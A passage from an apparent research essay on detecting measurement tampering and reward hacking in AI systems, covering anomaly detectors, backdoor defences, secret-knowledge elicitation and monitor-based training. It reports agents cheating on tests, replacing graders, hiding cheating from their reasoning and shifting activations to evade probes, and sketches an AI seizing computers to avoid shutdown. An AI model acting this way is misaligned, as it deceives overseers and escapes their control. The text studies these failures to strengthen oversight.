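Many of the detectors measure how far a new question's activations lie from those of the trusted questions. Ordinary distance is a poor measure because some activations vary a lot on normal inputs and others hardly vary, and many rise and fall together. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this:

*d*(*x*) = √[(*x* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*)]

*x* is the list of activations for the new question, and *μ* is their average on the trusted set. Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each activation varies on the trusted set and how each pair varies together. Multiplying by its inverse, Σ⁻¹, gives less weight to the kinds of difference from *μ* that are common in the trusted set.

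Suppose two activations each have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 on the trusted questions, with a correlation of 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. For a question with activations *a* and *b*, the formula becomes

*d*² = (*a*² − 1.8*ab* + *b*²) / 0.19

A question at (2, 2) has a distance of about 2.1, while one at (2, −2) has a distance of about 8.9. The two points are the same straight-line distance from the average, but the second breaks the usual pattern.

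### The quantum entropy score

A developer who has collected a batch of new questions can also look for directions in which the batch varies more than the trusted set does. The quantum entropy score uses this idea. Dong, Hopkins and Li (2019), in *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection*, introduced it for finding outliers, and Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, adapted it to find training images that an attacker had planted. The name comes from a term in the optimisation problem behind the formula and has nothing to do with quantum computers.

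Johnston and colleagues first rescale the activations so that the trusted questions have a variance of 1 in every direction, a step called whitening. If *h* is the list of rescaled activations for one question, its score is

τ = *h*ᵀ*Qh* / Tr(*Q*), where *Q* = exp[α(*S* − *I*) / (‖*S*‖ − 1)]

*S* is the covariance matrix of the rescaled batch, and ‖*S*‖ is the batch's largest variance in any direction. *I* is the identity matrix, which *S* would equal if the batch varied exactly as the trusted set does. Tr(*Q*) is the sum of *Q*'s diagonal entries, and α sets how strongly the score favours directions with extra variance. If α is 0, every direction counts equally, and the score is the squared Mahalanobis distance divided by the number of dimensions. If α is very large, only the direction with the most variance counts. Hayase and colleagues set α to 4.

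For example, suppose the batch varies in two directions, with a variance of 1 in the first and 5 in the second. With α = 4, the second direction gets *e*⁴ (about 55) times as much weight as the first. A question three units from the average scores 0.16 if it differs in the first direction and 8.8 if it differs in the second. With α = 0, it would score 4.5 in either case.

This helps if the extra variance comes from Bob's questions, but it may also come from the difference between easy and hard questions. EleutherAI found both sources of variance in one of Mistral's middle layers on questions about city populations. The direction with the most variance separated Bob's questions from Alice's, and the next separated the trusted easy questions from Alice's hard ones.

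### Good averages and uneven results

The quantum entropy score was the best detector on both models that Johnston and colleagues tested, with an average AUROC of 0.936 for Mistral 7B and 0.791 for Llama 3.1 8B. The Mahalanobis distance on activations, which can judge each question as it arrives, averaged 0.816 and 0.741. The quantum entropy averages hide large differences between tasks:

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
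|---|---|---|
| Addition, subtraction, multiplication, modular addition | 1.00 on each | 1.00 on each |
| Squaring | – | 1.00 |
| Is this city in the northern hemisphere? | 1.00 | 0.62 (rule not learned) |
| Does this city have a large population? | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| Is this review positive? | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| Does one sentence imply another? | 0.81 | 0.57 (rule not learned) |
| Is this answer to a science question right? | 0.64 | 0.39 (rule not learned) |

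On three tasks, Llama never learned to behave differently for the Bob-like names, so there was little for a detector to find. Johnston and colleagues say they excluded such cases, but the average of 0.791 includes all three and would be about 0.90 without them. The science questions are also flawed, because over 99% of the easy ones happen to have the answer "true" and over 99% of the hard ones "false".

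On the population and review questions, however, Llama did learn the faulty rule and the detector did poorly. EleutherAI called the Llama results "discouraging" because they suggest that a model can develop unusual behaviour that matters in practice and that these methods don't reliably detect. Llama was also the more capable of the two models, though two models are too few to show a trend.

On modular addition, the detector scored 1.00 even though Mistral largely failed to learn Bob's rule. A detector that responded only to faulty reasoning should have scored close to 0.5. This one was probably responding to the name again, since fine-tuning had taught the model to sort all 32 names into two groups. The same may be true of one of the more encouraging results, an AUROC of 0.926 for Mistral on questions where both rules give the same answer. Those questions are the most like a fake positive,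 because the output doesn't show which rule the model used.

How well the detectors worked depended mostly on how far apart the two groups of activations were. Johnston and colleagues measured this separation as

(average for Alice − average for Bob)² / total variance

No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. A developer cannot use the ratio to predict whether a detector will work, because calculating it requires knowing which cases are anomalous.

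The researchers also tried features closer to ARC's idea of a mechanism. Attribution patching estimates how much the model's answer would change if part of its computation were replaced, for instance with that part's average output. EleutherAI's *mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that these methods did not consistently beat ones that look only at activations. There were exceptions, such as Mistral on questions about whether one sentence implies another, where attribution patching reached 0.957 and activations with the same scoring rule reached 0.513. Combining the two did not help overall, and EleutherAI then lowered the priority of this work.

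### Functional attribution

An adversary can evade detectors that rely on activations. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) instead look for shared mechanisms by making many small changes to a model's weights and recording the model's loss on each input after each one. If two inputs depend on the same parts of the model, a change that raises the loss on one should usually raise it on the other.

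For a new input *x*, they first record the model's own answer *ŷ*, so nobody needs to know the right answer. The score is then

score(*x*) = average over trusted *z* of Cov[ℓ(*z*; *w*), ℓ(*x*, *ŷ*; *w*)]

where ℓ is the loss and *w* is a random set of weights near the trained ones. A low score means that the trusted examples do not explain the model's behaviour on *x*. In practice they usually replace the covariance with a correlation, because the loss on anomalous inputs tends to swing widely and would distort the covariance.

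Here are some invented losses for four slightly altered copies of a model:

| Copy | Trusted input | New input A | New input B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The loss on A moves exactly with the loss on the trusted input, so their correlation is 1. The loss on B varies too, but its correlation with the loss on the trusted input is 0, so the detector would flag B.

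The argument for why this should work concerns backdoors. Changing the weights in some directions quickly damages the model's normal answers, while changing them in others, called flat directions, hardly affects them. A backdoor has to leave normal behaviour intact or developers will notice it, so it should depend mostly on flat directions. For small changes, the covariance is roughly

*g*(*z*)ᵀ (β*H* + γ*I*)⁻¹ *g*(*x*)

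Here *g* lists how fast the loss on an input changes with each weight, *H* describes how sharply the loss on trusted data curves in each direction, and β and γ control how far the weights move. If the trusted input depends only on sharp directions and the new one only on flat directions, the product is zero. Real inputs depend on some of each, so the separation is never complete.

This argument might apply less well to tampering than to backdoors. A coding agent that rewrites a test uses much the same skills as one that fixes the code, so the loss on tampering examples could move with the loss on trusted ones, and the method would then miss the tampering. An honest but new plan, such as the wall that stops a robber, could depend on weights that the trusted examples barely use, which would cause a false alarm.

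### Results on backdoors

On image classifiers with backdoors, the method's average Defense Effectiveness Rating was 0.93, against 0.83 for the next best defence. This rating is not an AUROC. It is

(fall in the attack's success rate − fall in normal accuracy + 1) / 2

with any negative fall counted as zero. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. One that cuts the attack's success from 95% to 5% and lowers normal accuracy from 93% to 89% scores (0.90 − 0.04 + 1) / 2 = 0.93. The averages cover 25 combinations of attack and dataset. Keenan and colleagues chose the cut-off that gave the best rating for each method that scores inputs one by one, including their own, and a developer who doesn't know which inputs are backdoored could not do that.

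On language models, the method's AUROC ranged from 0.982 to 1.000. Its advantage was small when the trigger was a fixed tag in the prompt and the model had learned the backdoor thoroughly. It was much larger for a model that turned hostile when a short biography indicated that the user was a software engineer. On that model, the method scored 0.982, compared with 0.761 for the best of four activation-based detectors and 0.554 for the Mahalanobis distance. This test is more informative because the model has to infer the trigger from the text, so a detector cannot rely on one odd string.

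Keenan and colleagues also separated Alice from Bob perfectly on a quirky addition model. But their trusted and test questions were equally difficult, and activation-based detectors had already reached 1.00 on addition with the harder split. The population and review questions would be a better test, since those detectors did poorly on them with Llama.

The method takes about 12 seconds per example on a language model with 2 billion parameters, compared with about 0.1 seconds for detectors that use activations. However, it tolerates some mistakes in the trusted set. When 5% of the trusted images for one classifier contained the backdoor's trigger, the method's AUROC fell only from 0.984 to 0.931.

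### Recovering what a model hides

An anomaly detector raises an alarm but doesn't reveal where the diamond in the vault is. Other researchers have tried to recover the hidden information itself. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. They could recover the word both with and without access to the model's internals.

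*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) tested more kinds of secret. One model knew a secret word, another followed an encoded instruction, and a third acted on the user's gender while denying that it knew the user's gender. A separate language model, acting as an auditor, tried to guess each secret from the output of different elicitation techniques. The most effective techniques wrote the start of a confession, such as "My secret is:", and let the model finish it. Techniques that read the model's activations also helped the auditor, but less.

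Researchers had trained those models to conceal things for the experiment. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt and Cywiński, 2026) instead studies Chinese models that give false or misleading answers because of censorship. Showing the models a few examples, removing the usual chat format, and fine-tuning on general honesty data were the most reliable ways to get more truthful answers. Asking the censored model to classify its own responses detected false answers almost as well as asking an uncensored model to classify them. Probes trained on unrelated data could also be used to detect false answers, with less compute.

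Asking therefore works better than the vault example might suggest, at least for facts that people can put into words and have written about.

Some newer methods use a language model to read activations. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains models to answer ordinary questions about another model's activations. These oracles can recover information that fine-tuning put into the other model, even when the information isn't in that model's input text. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside the model itself, which has direct access to the model's internal states and reports on them. Using a trained reader brings a new risk, because fine-tuning can leave the reader unable to report particular concepts, as *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) warns. An owner who asked such a reader about the diamond could take its failure to report a problem as evidence that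 the diamond is safe.

### How closely planted behaviour resembles tampering

Researchers plant backdoors and quirks in models so that they know exactly when the unusual mechanism is active. But in most respects, planted behaviour probably makes detection look easier than it would be for tampering that an AI learned from rewards.

When researchers plant a behavior in a model using a small, narrow set of training examples, the training can leave distinctive traces in the model's activations, which makes methods that read activations look unrealistically effective. Cywiński and colleagues tried to prevent this in two of their models by adding ten times as many unrelated chat examples. Tampering learned over long, varied training might leave fainter traces, or none that stand out from everything else the model learned.

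Planted behaviour also tends to switch on and off with a name or a tag, and Bob has only one faulty rule per task. A real agent could tamper in many different ways, depending on what it can reach, and might mix tampering with honest work in the same plan. Such variety would hurt the quantum entropy score in particular, because the score relies on anomalous cases pointing in a shared direction, and a batch of different tricks might not have one.

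The outputs differ too. The backdoored language models gave a fixed hostile reply, which a text search would catch without access to the model's internals. The quirky models are a better comparison because Alice and Bob choose from the same two answers. But Bob follows simple mistaken rules, which requires much less planning than forging a bank's website.

Backdoors may in one respect be harder to detect than measurement tampering, because an attacker can design a backdoor to be hard to find. The theorems on backdoor defence show that in some settings no fast detector could find such a backdoor. If an AI happens to learn to use a looped tape because doing so earns more reward, training does not encourage it to hide the computation involved, unless training also penalises it when a detector raises an alarm.

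Johnston and colleagues conclude that testing whether anomaly detection works for a real task requires a benchmark much closer to that task. The 2023 tampering datasets are closer in one way, since their fake positives contain no planted name or tag, but their tampering did not come from an AI seeking reward either. A more direct test would use agents that learned to cheat in ordinary training, like the o3 model that replaced its own grader. Researchers could check the code to see which solutions were honest, then test whether a detector fitted only to easy, honest solutions flags the dishonest ones.

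## Using a tampering detector on an AI system in training

Most of the detectors described so far were tested on fixed sets of examples. An AI in training keeps producing new examples, and what it learns depends partly on how developers use the detector.

### From a fixed dataset to a model that acts

Suppose developers have a trusted set from training the vault's AI to imitate human guards, and now want to reward it for results. They could use a tampering detector in a loop:

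1. Let the AI guard the vault many times, and record its actions and the measurements from each episode.
2. Copy the AI, give the copy an extra output for each measurement, and train it to predict the measurements from the recorded situation and actions. The copy is now a measurement predictor.
3. Turn the predictor into a detector, for example by training an evidence probe on its activations.
4. Score every episode whose measurements are all good, and remove or penalise the most suspicious ones.
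5. Train the original AI on the result and start again, because the updated AI may use new tricks.

It makes sense to start from a copy of the AI because the copy can probably represent any trick the AI can plan. A smaller, separate model might not be able to represent the trick.

This loop gradually deprives the evidence probe of training data. The probe needs episodes with mixed measurements, but the AI earns its reward only when all of them are good, so it learns to stop tampering in ways that fool only some of the sensors. Developers could keep the failed attempts from earlier rounds, but these may not resemble later tampering. They could train another copy of the AI to fool some sensors and not others, but tampering on request may look different inside a model from tampering learned for reward. They could also install sensors that the AI doesn't know about, which would help until their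 readings started to affect the reward and the AI could learn to fool them too.

### What a flag is worth

Developers have to choose a cut-off for removing suspicious episodes. Suppose the cut-off flags 90% of fake positives and 10% of real positives. How useful the flags are depends on how common tampering is. The table shows what happens to 1,000 good-looking results.

| | 200 are fake | 10 are fake |
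|---|---|---|
| Fakes flagged | 180 | 9 |
| Real successes flagged | 80 | 99 |
| Share of flags that are right | 69% | 8% |
| Results left after removing flagged ones | 740 | 892 |
| Fakes among those left | 20 (2.7%) | 1 (0.1%) |

Removing the flagged results before training is reasonable in both cases, since it removes most of the fakes and discards only a tenth of the real successes. Penalising the AI for flagged results is much riskier when fakes are rare. With 10 fakes, developers would penalise 11 honest episodes for every dishonest one, and the AI might learn to avoid whatever sets off false alarms, such as good but unusual plans. A single flag would also not be enough to conclude that the AI had tampered. Flags would still be useful for choosing what to investigate, because people could find 9 of the 10 fakes by examining 108 results instead of 1,000. That assumes people can recognise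 a fake on close examination, which may not be true in the vault example.

Developers usually won't know how many results are fake. They could remove a fixed share of the results, starting with the most suspicious, but if they removed 5% of 1,000 results and 200 were fake, at least 150 fakes would remain.

How developers remove an episode also matters. Many use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a training method that compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces the ones that score above average. In the earlier vault example, guarding the diamond and cleaning the lens gave a good reading 86% of the time, while looping the footage always did. If developers give flagged episodes a score of zero, guarding averages about 0.86 × 0.9 = 0.77 and looping averages 0.1, so training favours guarding.

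But if developers delete the flagged episodes and compare only the rest, the remaining loops still average 1 and the remaining guarding episodes about 0.85. Training then still favours looping, although there are fewer loops to learn from. Deletion works better if the AI instead imitates the good results that remain. From 100 episodes of each kind, it would imitate about 77 guarding episodes and 10 looping ones, and looping would become rarer with each round.

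### Actions that need checking in advance

If a single action, such as disabling every safety system in a power plant, could cause a catastrophe, measurements taken afterwards would come too late.

The benchmark's detectors can be used before the AI acts because they take a description of the plan as input and do not need the actual measurements. An overseer could look at the predicted measurements along with a score for how likely they are to be fake. If human review of every plan is too expensive, developers could train the predictor to forecast what a reviewer would conclude.

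The base rates are much worse when catastrophes are rare. If one planned action in 100,000 would be catastrophic, the detector above would stop about 10,000 harmless actions and have a 90% chance of stopping the catastrophic one. Using it might be practical for a short list of irreversible actions, but not for everything an AI does. The detector's mistakes may also not be random. If the predictor is a copy of the AI and shares its aims, it might give false predictions exactly when the AI is planning something terrible.

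Some catastrophes would not involve false measurements. An AI that seized other computers to stop anyone from shutting down its power plant could leave the plant's meters accurate, so a tampering detector for the plant would have no tampering to detect. If the AI did this slowly, developers might notice its effects on other systems they measure.

### How often current agents cheat

AI systems in use today provide many real examples. In 2025, METR found that o3 cheated in about 30% of its runs on one set of AI research tasks, but in fewer than 1% of runs on a broader set of software tasks. According to a summary of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), agents cheated in at least 16% of their successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more.

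Instructions reduce cheating but don't eliminate it. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of a 2026 Anthropic report, describes how often two models cheated on coding problems that can't be solved without cheating. Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of them, and on 20% when the prompt discouraged cheating. The older Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 45%, and on 37.5% with the same kind of prompt.

The security startup Gray Swan runs a public tracker that includes 25 scenarios in which agents can cheat. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8%, and that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both cheated 4.1% of the time. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports the highest rates, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

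These rates depend heavily on the test. Opus 5.5 has a rate of 11% on CheatBench, a test from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. That is the lowest of any model, but well above its 4.1% on Gray Swan's tracker. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports a rate of 78% for Grok. The differences between models probably come more from training than from ability. The UK's AI Security Institute found no connection between capability and cheating in its cybersecurity tests, and CyberScoop reports that the institute's researchers blame training techniques.

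GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash are at opposite ends of Gray Swan's ranking. If their percentages in that ranking were also the shares of their good-looking results that were fake, only about 7% of the example detector's flags would be right for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 94% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Even after every flagged Gemini result was removed, 16% of the remaining results would be fake.

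### Which cheats are measurement tampering

These figures combine many kinds of cheating, so none of them is a rate of measurement tampering. For example, *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 leading models on tasks where they could skip a required check, work out answers from nearby data, or alter the functions that evaluate them. Of these, only altering the evaluation functions clearly fits the definition of measurement tampering.

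| Behaviour | Effect on the measurements | Measurement tampering? |
|---|---|---|
| Editing a test or replacing the grader so that wrong code passes | They report success that did not occur | Yes |
| Faking a 3D rendering with an image generator | The picture suggests a 3D model that does not exist | Yes |
| Recognising the test inputs and printing the expected outputs | The tests pass, but the program fails on other inputs | Disputed |
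| Finding a hidden answer key | The answer is right, but the score exaggerates the AI's ability | Depends on what the score is for |
| Skipping a required check | Often none | Usually not |

Programmers call the behaviour in the third row special-casing. ARC's definition would probably count it as tampering, although one could say that the tests are merely too weak, since they run as written and correctly show that the program handles their inputs. Programs normally pass a test by computing the answer, but this one passes because it recognises the tests. The earlier function, in contrast, happened to pass by doubling its first number.

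As the answer key example shows, a developer has to decide what counts as the outcome. If a company needs the solution to a problem, an agent that finds a correct one online has produced the outcome, even if it broke a rule. But if the company is testing whether the agent can solve such problems itself, a copied solution gives a false score.

People can often catch current coding agents cheating without reading their activations. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents programming problems whose tests they could easily edit or special-case. A language model judge was highly effective at detecting unambiguous cheating, and extra hidden tests improved detection only slightly. Coding is therefore a good place to test detectors that read activations, since researchers can check whether the detectors are right.

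### Detecting cheating from activations

Jiang and colleagues did this on a large scale with Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. The model had up to three turns to solve each programming problem. In some runs it could edit the tests, and in others it could change only its solution. A stronger language model, GPT-5.4, then judged most of the 173,561 attempts for signs of cheating, and a fixed rule labelled the rest honest. The test set contained only new problems.

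The best activation-only detector tested averages the scores of the eight most suspicious tokens in a response. It reached an AUROC of 0.987 when comparing attempts at the same problem and added only about 3 milliseconds of computing time. A detector that used only simple features of the finished files did almost as well, at 0.985. The activations were more useful when the tests were read-only and the model had to special-case them (0.997 against 0.973), while the file features were more useful when the model could edit the tests.

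The combined detector, which scored 0.997, caught 99% of the cheating while flagging 1% of honest attempts. At those rates, 1,000 good-looking results that included 10 fakes would produce about 20 flags, half of them correct. This is far better than the 8% in the earlier example, but the detector had labels for more than 26,000 cases of cheating, and the owner of the vault would not have such labels.

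Jiang and colleagues also trained detectors to recognise only successful cheating, in which the visible tests passed and the hidden ones failed, so an agent that deleted one test and failed another counted as a negative example. When the model could edit the tests, these detectors usually gave cheating attempts lower scores than honest ones, with AUROCs as low as 0.133. Failed tampering is therefore worth labelling as tampering, which is also the assumption behind the evidence probe.

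The high scores may not carry over to ordinary use, because Qwen3-8B was prompted to pass the tests "by any means necessary". Cheating under that instruction may be easier to recognise than cheating disguised as honest work.

Wilhelm and colleagues got their labels differently, by fine-tuning one version of a model on examples of reward hacking and another on ordinary instructions. They then trained sparse autoencoders, which re-express a model's activations as a small number of active features, and classifiers that used those features to tell the two versions apart. The classifiers might therefore have learned differences between the versions that are unrelated to cheating. Jiang and colleagues avoided this problem by labelling individual attempts from a single model.

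A detector trained at one point may also stop working as the model changes. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) describes probes that track such changes by measuring how a model represents whether code is correct, what score it will get and whether it exploits the grader. The model reads the same honest solutions, cheats and ordinary failures at every stage of training, so any change in the probes' scores must come from the model.

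### When the training signal includes the detector

If developers penalise flagged episodes, the AI can earn more reward by stopping the tampering or by tampering in ways the detector misses. A training run at Google shows how this can go wrong when the detector reads what a model writes. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that, in the Google run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was also applied to the written reasoning by mistake.

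The run was small, and Google did not use it for a product. According to a passage of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), references to cheating in the model's reasoning fell by 61%, but signs of cheating in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of cheats that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run where the reasoning was hidden from the reward process, the model mentioned cheating about as often at the end as at the start, which is good evidence that the penalty made the model mention cheating less.

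OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) had already reported much the same result from a deliberate test. Penalising "bad thoughts" did not stop most of the misbehaviour and taught models to hide their intent. Google's policy is now to avoid using its monitors' outputs as a training signal, according to thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*.

A model can often leave a sentence about cheating out of its written reasoning and still cheat, but it can't cheat without some computation that produces the cheating. This gives some reason to hope that activations are harder to disguise than written reasoning. However, a probe detects only particular patterns, and the model might be able to do the same computation in a form the probe doesn't recognise. We therefore can't use Google's percentages to estimate how quickly a probe would fail, but the pressure to evade it is the same.

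In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on coding problems where it could cheat by redefining the function that runs the tests. Nobody had prompted or fine-tuned the model to cheat, but without a monitor it learned to do so in all ten training runs. When the researchers penalised responses flagged by a probe they had trained on other kinds of data, most runs still ended in cheating.

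The model evaded the probe in two stages. It first found cheats the probe had never detected. Later, its activations changed so that the probe gave lower scores to the same text. Wong and colleagues measured this change by running the probe on both the trained and the original model's activations for the same responses. The model learned to shift its activations even though training never gave it direct access to the probe, only a lower reward when the probe flagged a response.

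How accurate a monitor was before training did not predict how well it would work. Wong and colleagues simulated monitors that knew the right answer but gave the wrong one at random in 10% or 30% of cases. These suppressed cheating as well as or better than real monitors that were equally accurate or more so, because random errors leave nothing for the model to exploit. With the 10% version, a cheat earned 3.5 points when missed and 0.5 when caught, so its average was

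0.1 × 3.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.8

Honest attempts earned about 1.25 on average, although the model solved only around 35% of the problems. The 90% detection rate in the earlier base-rate example is reassuring only if the AI can't learn which fakes the detector misses.

Jiang and colleagues got much better results when they used their activation-based detectors to penalise Qwen3-8B. Without a penalty, 82–91% of the solutions that passed the visible tests were cheats. With a strong penalty, that share fell to 1–5%, and the share of all attempts that passed honestly rose from 5–8% to 27–32%. Only about half of these honest solutions also passed the hidden tests, so the visible tests still missed many ordinary bugs.

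The penalty had to be large to discourage cheating. The model earned 1 for passing the visible tests, minus a weight times the detector's score, which ranged from 0 to 1. With a weight of 0.5, a cheat scored 1 by the detector still earned 0.5, while an honest attempt that failed earned 0. At that weight, 81% of passing solutions were still cheats.

The two studies' results conflict less than they seem to, because the detectors had different training data. Jiang and colleagues trained theirs on many labelled cheats from the same model and the same sort of task, whereas Wong and colleagues' first probe was trained on a different model and different tasks. When Wong and colleagues trained a probe on cheating from three of their own runs, it suppressed cheating in repeats of those runs and in new ones. In the new runs, though, the model's activations still shifted in a way that lowered the probe's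 scores. A detector can therefore lose accuracy while the rate of cheating looks fine, and Jiang and colleagues' longest run, at 360 training steps, may be too short to reveal the problem.

In Wong and colleagues' runs with probes, leaving flagged responses out of training instead of penalising them prevented this shift. The model still learned to cheat in ways the probe had missed from the start, as expected if undetected cheats keep their full reward. The heaviest graded penalty caused a different failure in 40% of runs, where the model ended up giving only wrong answers that scored low on the probe. Without any monitor, the model cheated in 60% of runs on an easier set of problems, compared with 100% on the standard set, perhaps because honest work earned more reward on the easier problems.

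The same ideas had mixed results on two other tasks. Wong and colleagues also trained the model to answer medical questions, where it could gain reward by agreeing with patients' wrong guesses, and to write biographies, where it could gain reward by inventing facts. Their improved probe reduced the medical cheating to the level of a model trained without the loophole, but it helped only slightly on the biographies. It had caught 68% of the invented facts in its own training data, but only about 30% of the kind that emerged during the model's training.

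Developers can check whether a model has learned to evade a detector by keeping a second detector out of training and seeing whether the two disagree. The spare detector should rely on different evidence. When Wong and colleagues' model learned to fool a language model that judged its code, partly by adding reassuring explanations, the judge's accuracy on those runs fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by 30–34%. Jiang and colleagues had more success with a spare detector of a different type. They trained a model against a detector that looked only at the words in its code, and the model learned to cheat without writing comments. By step 240, the word detector missed 339 of 344 cheats, while a detector that read activations and wasn't used in training still caught 96% of them.
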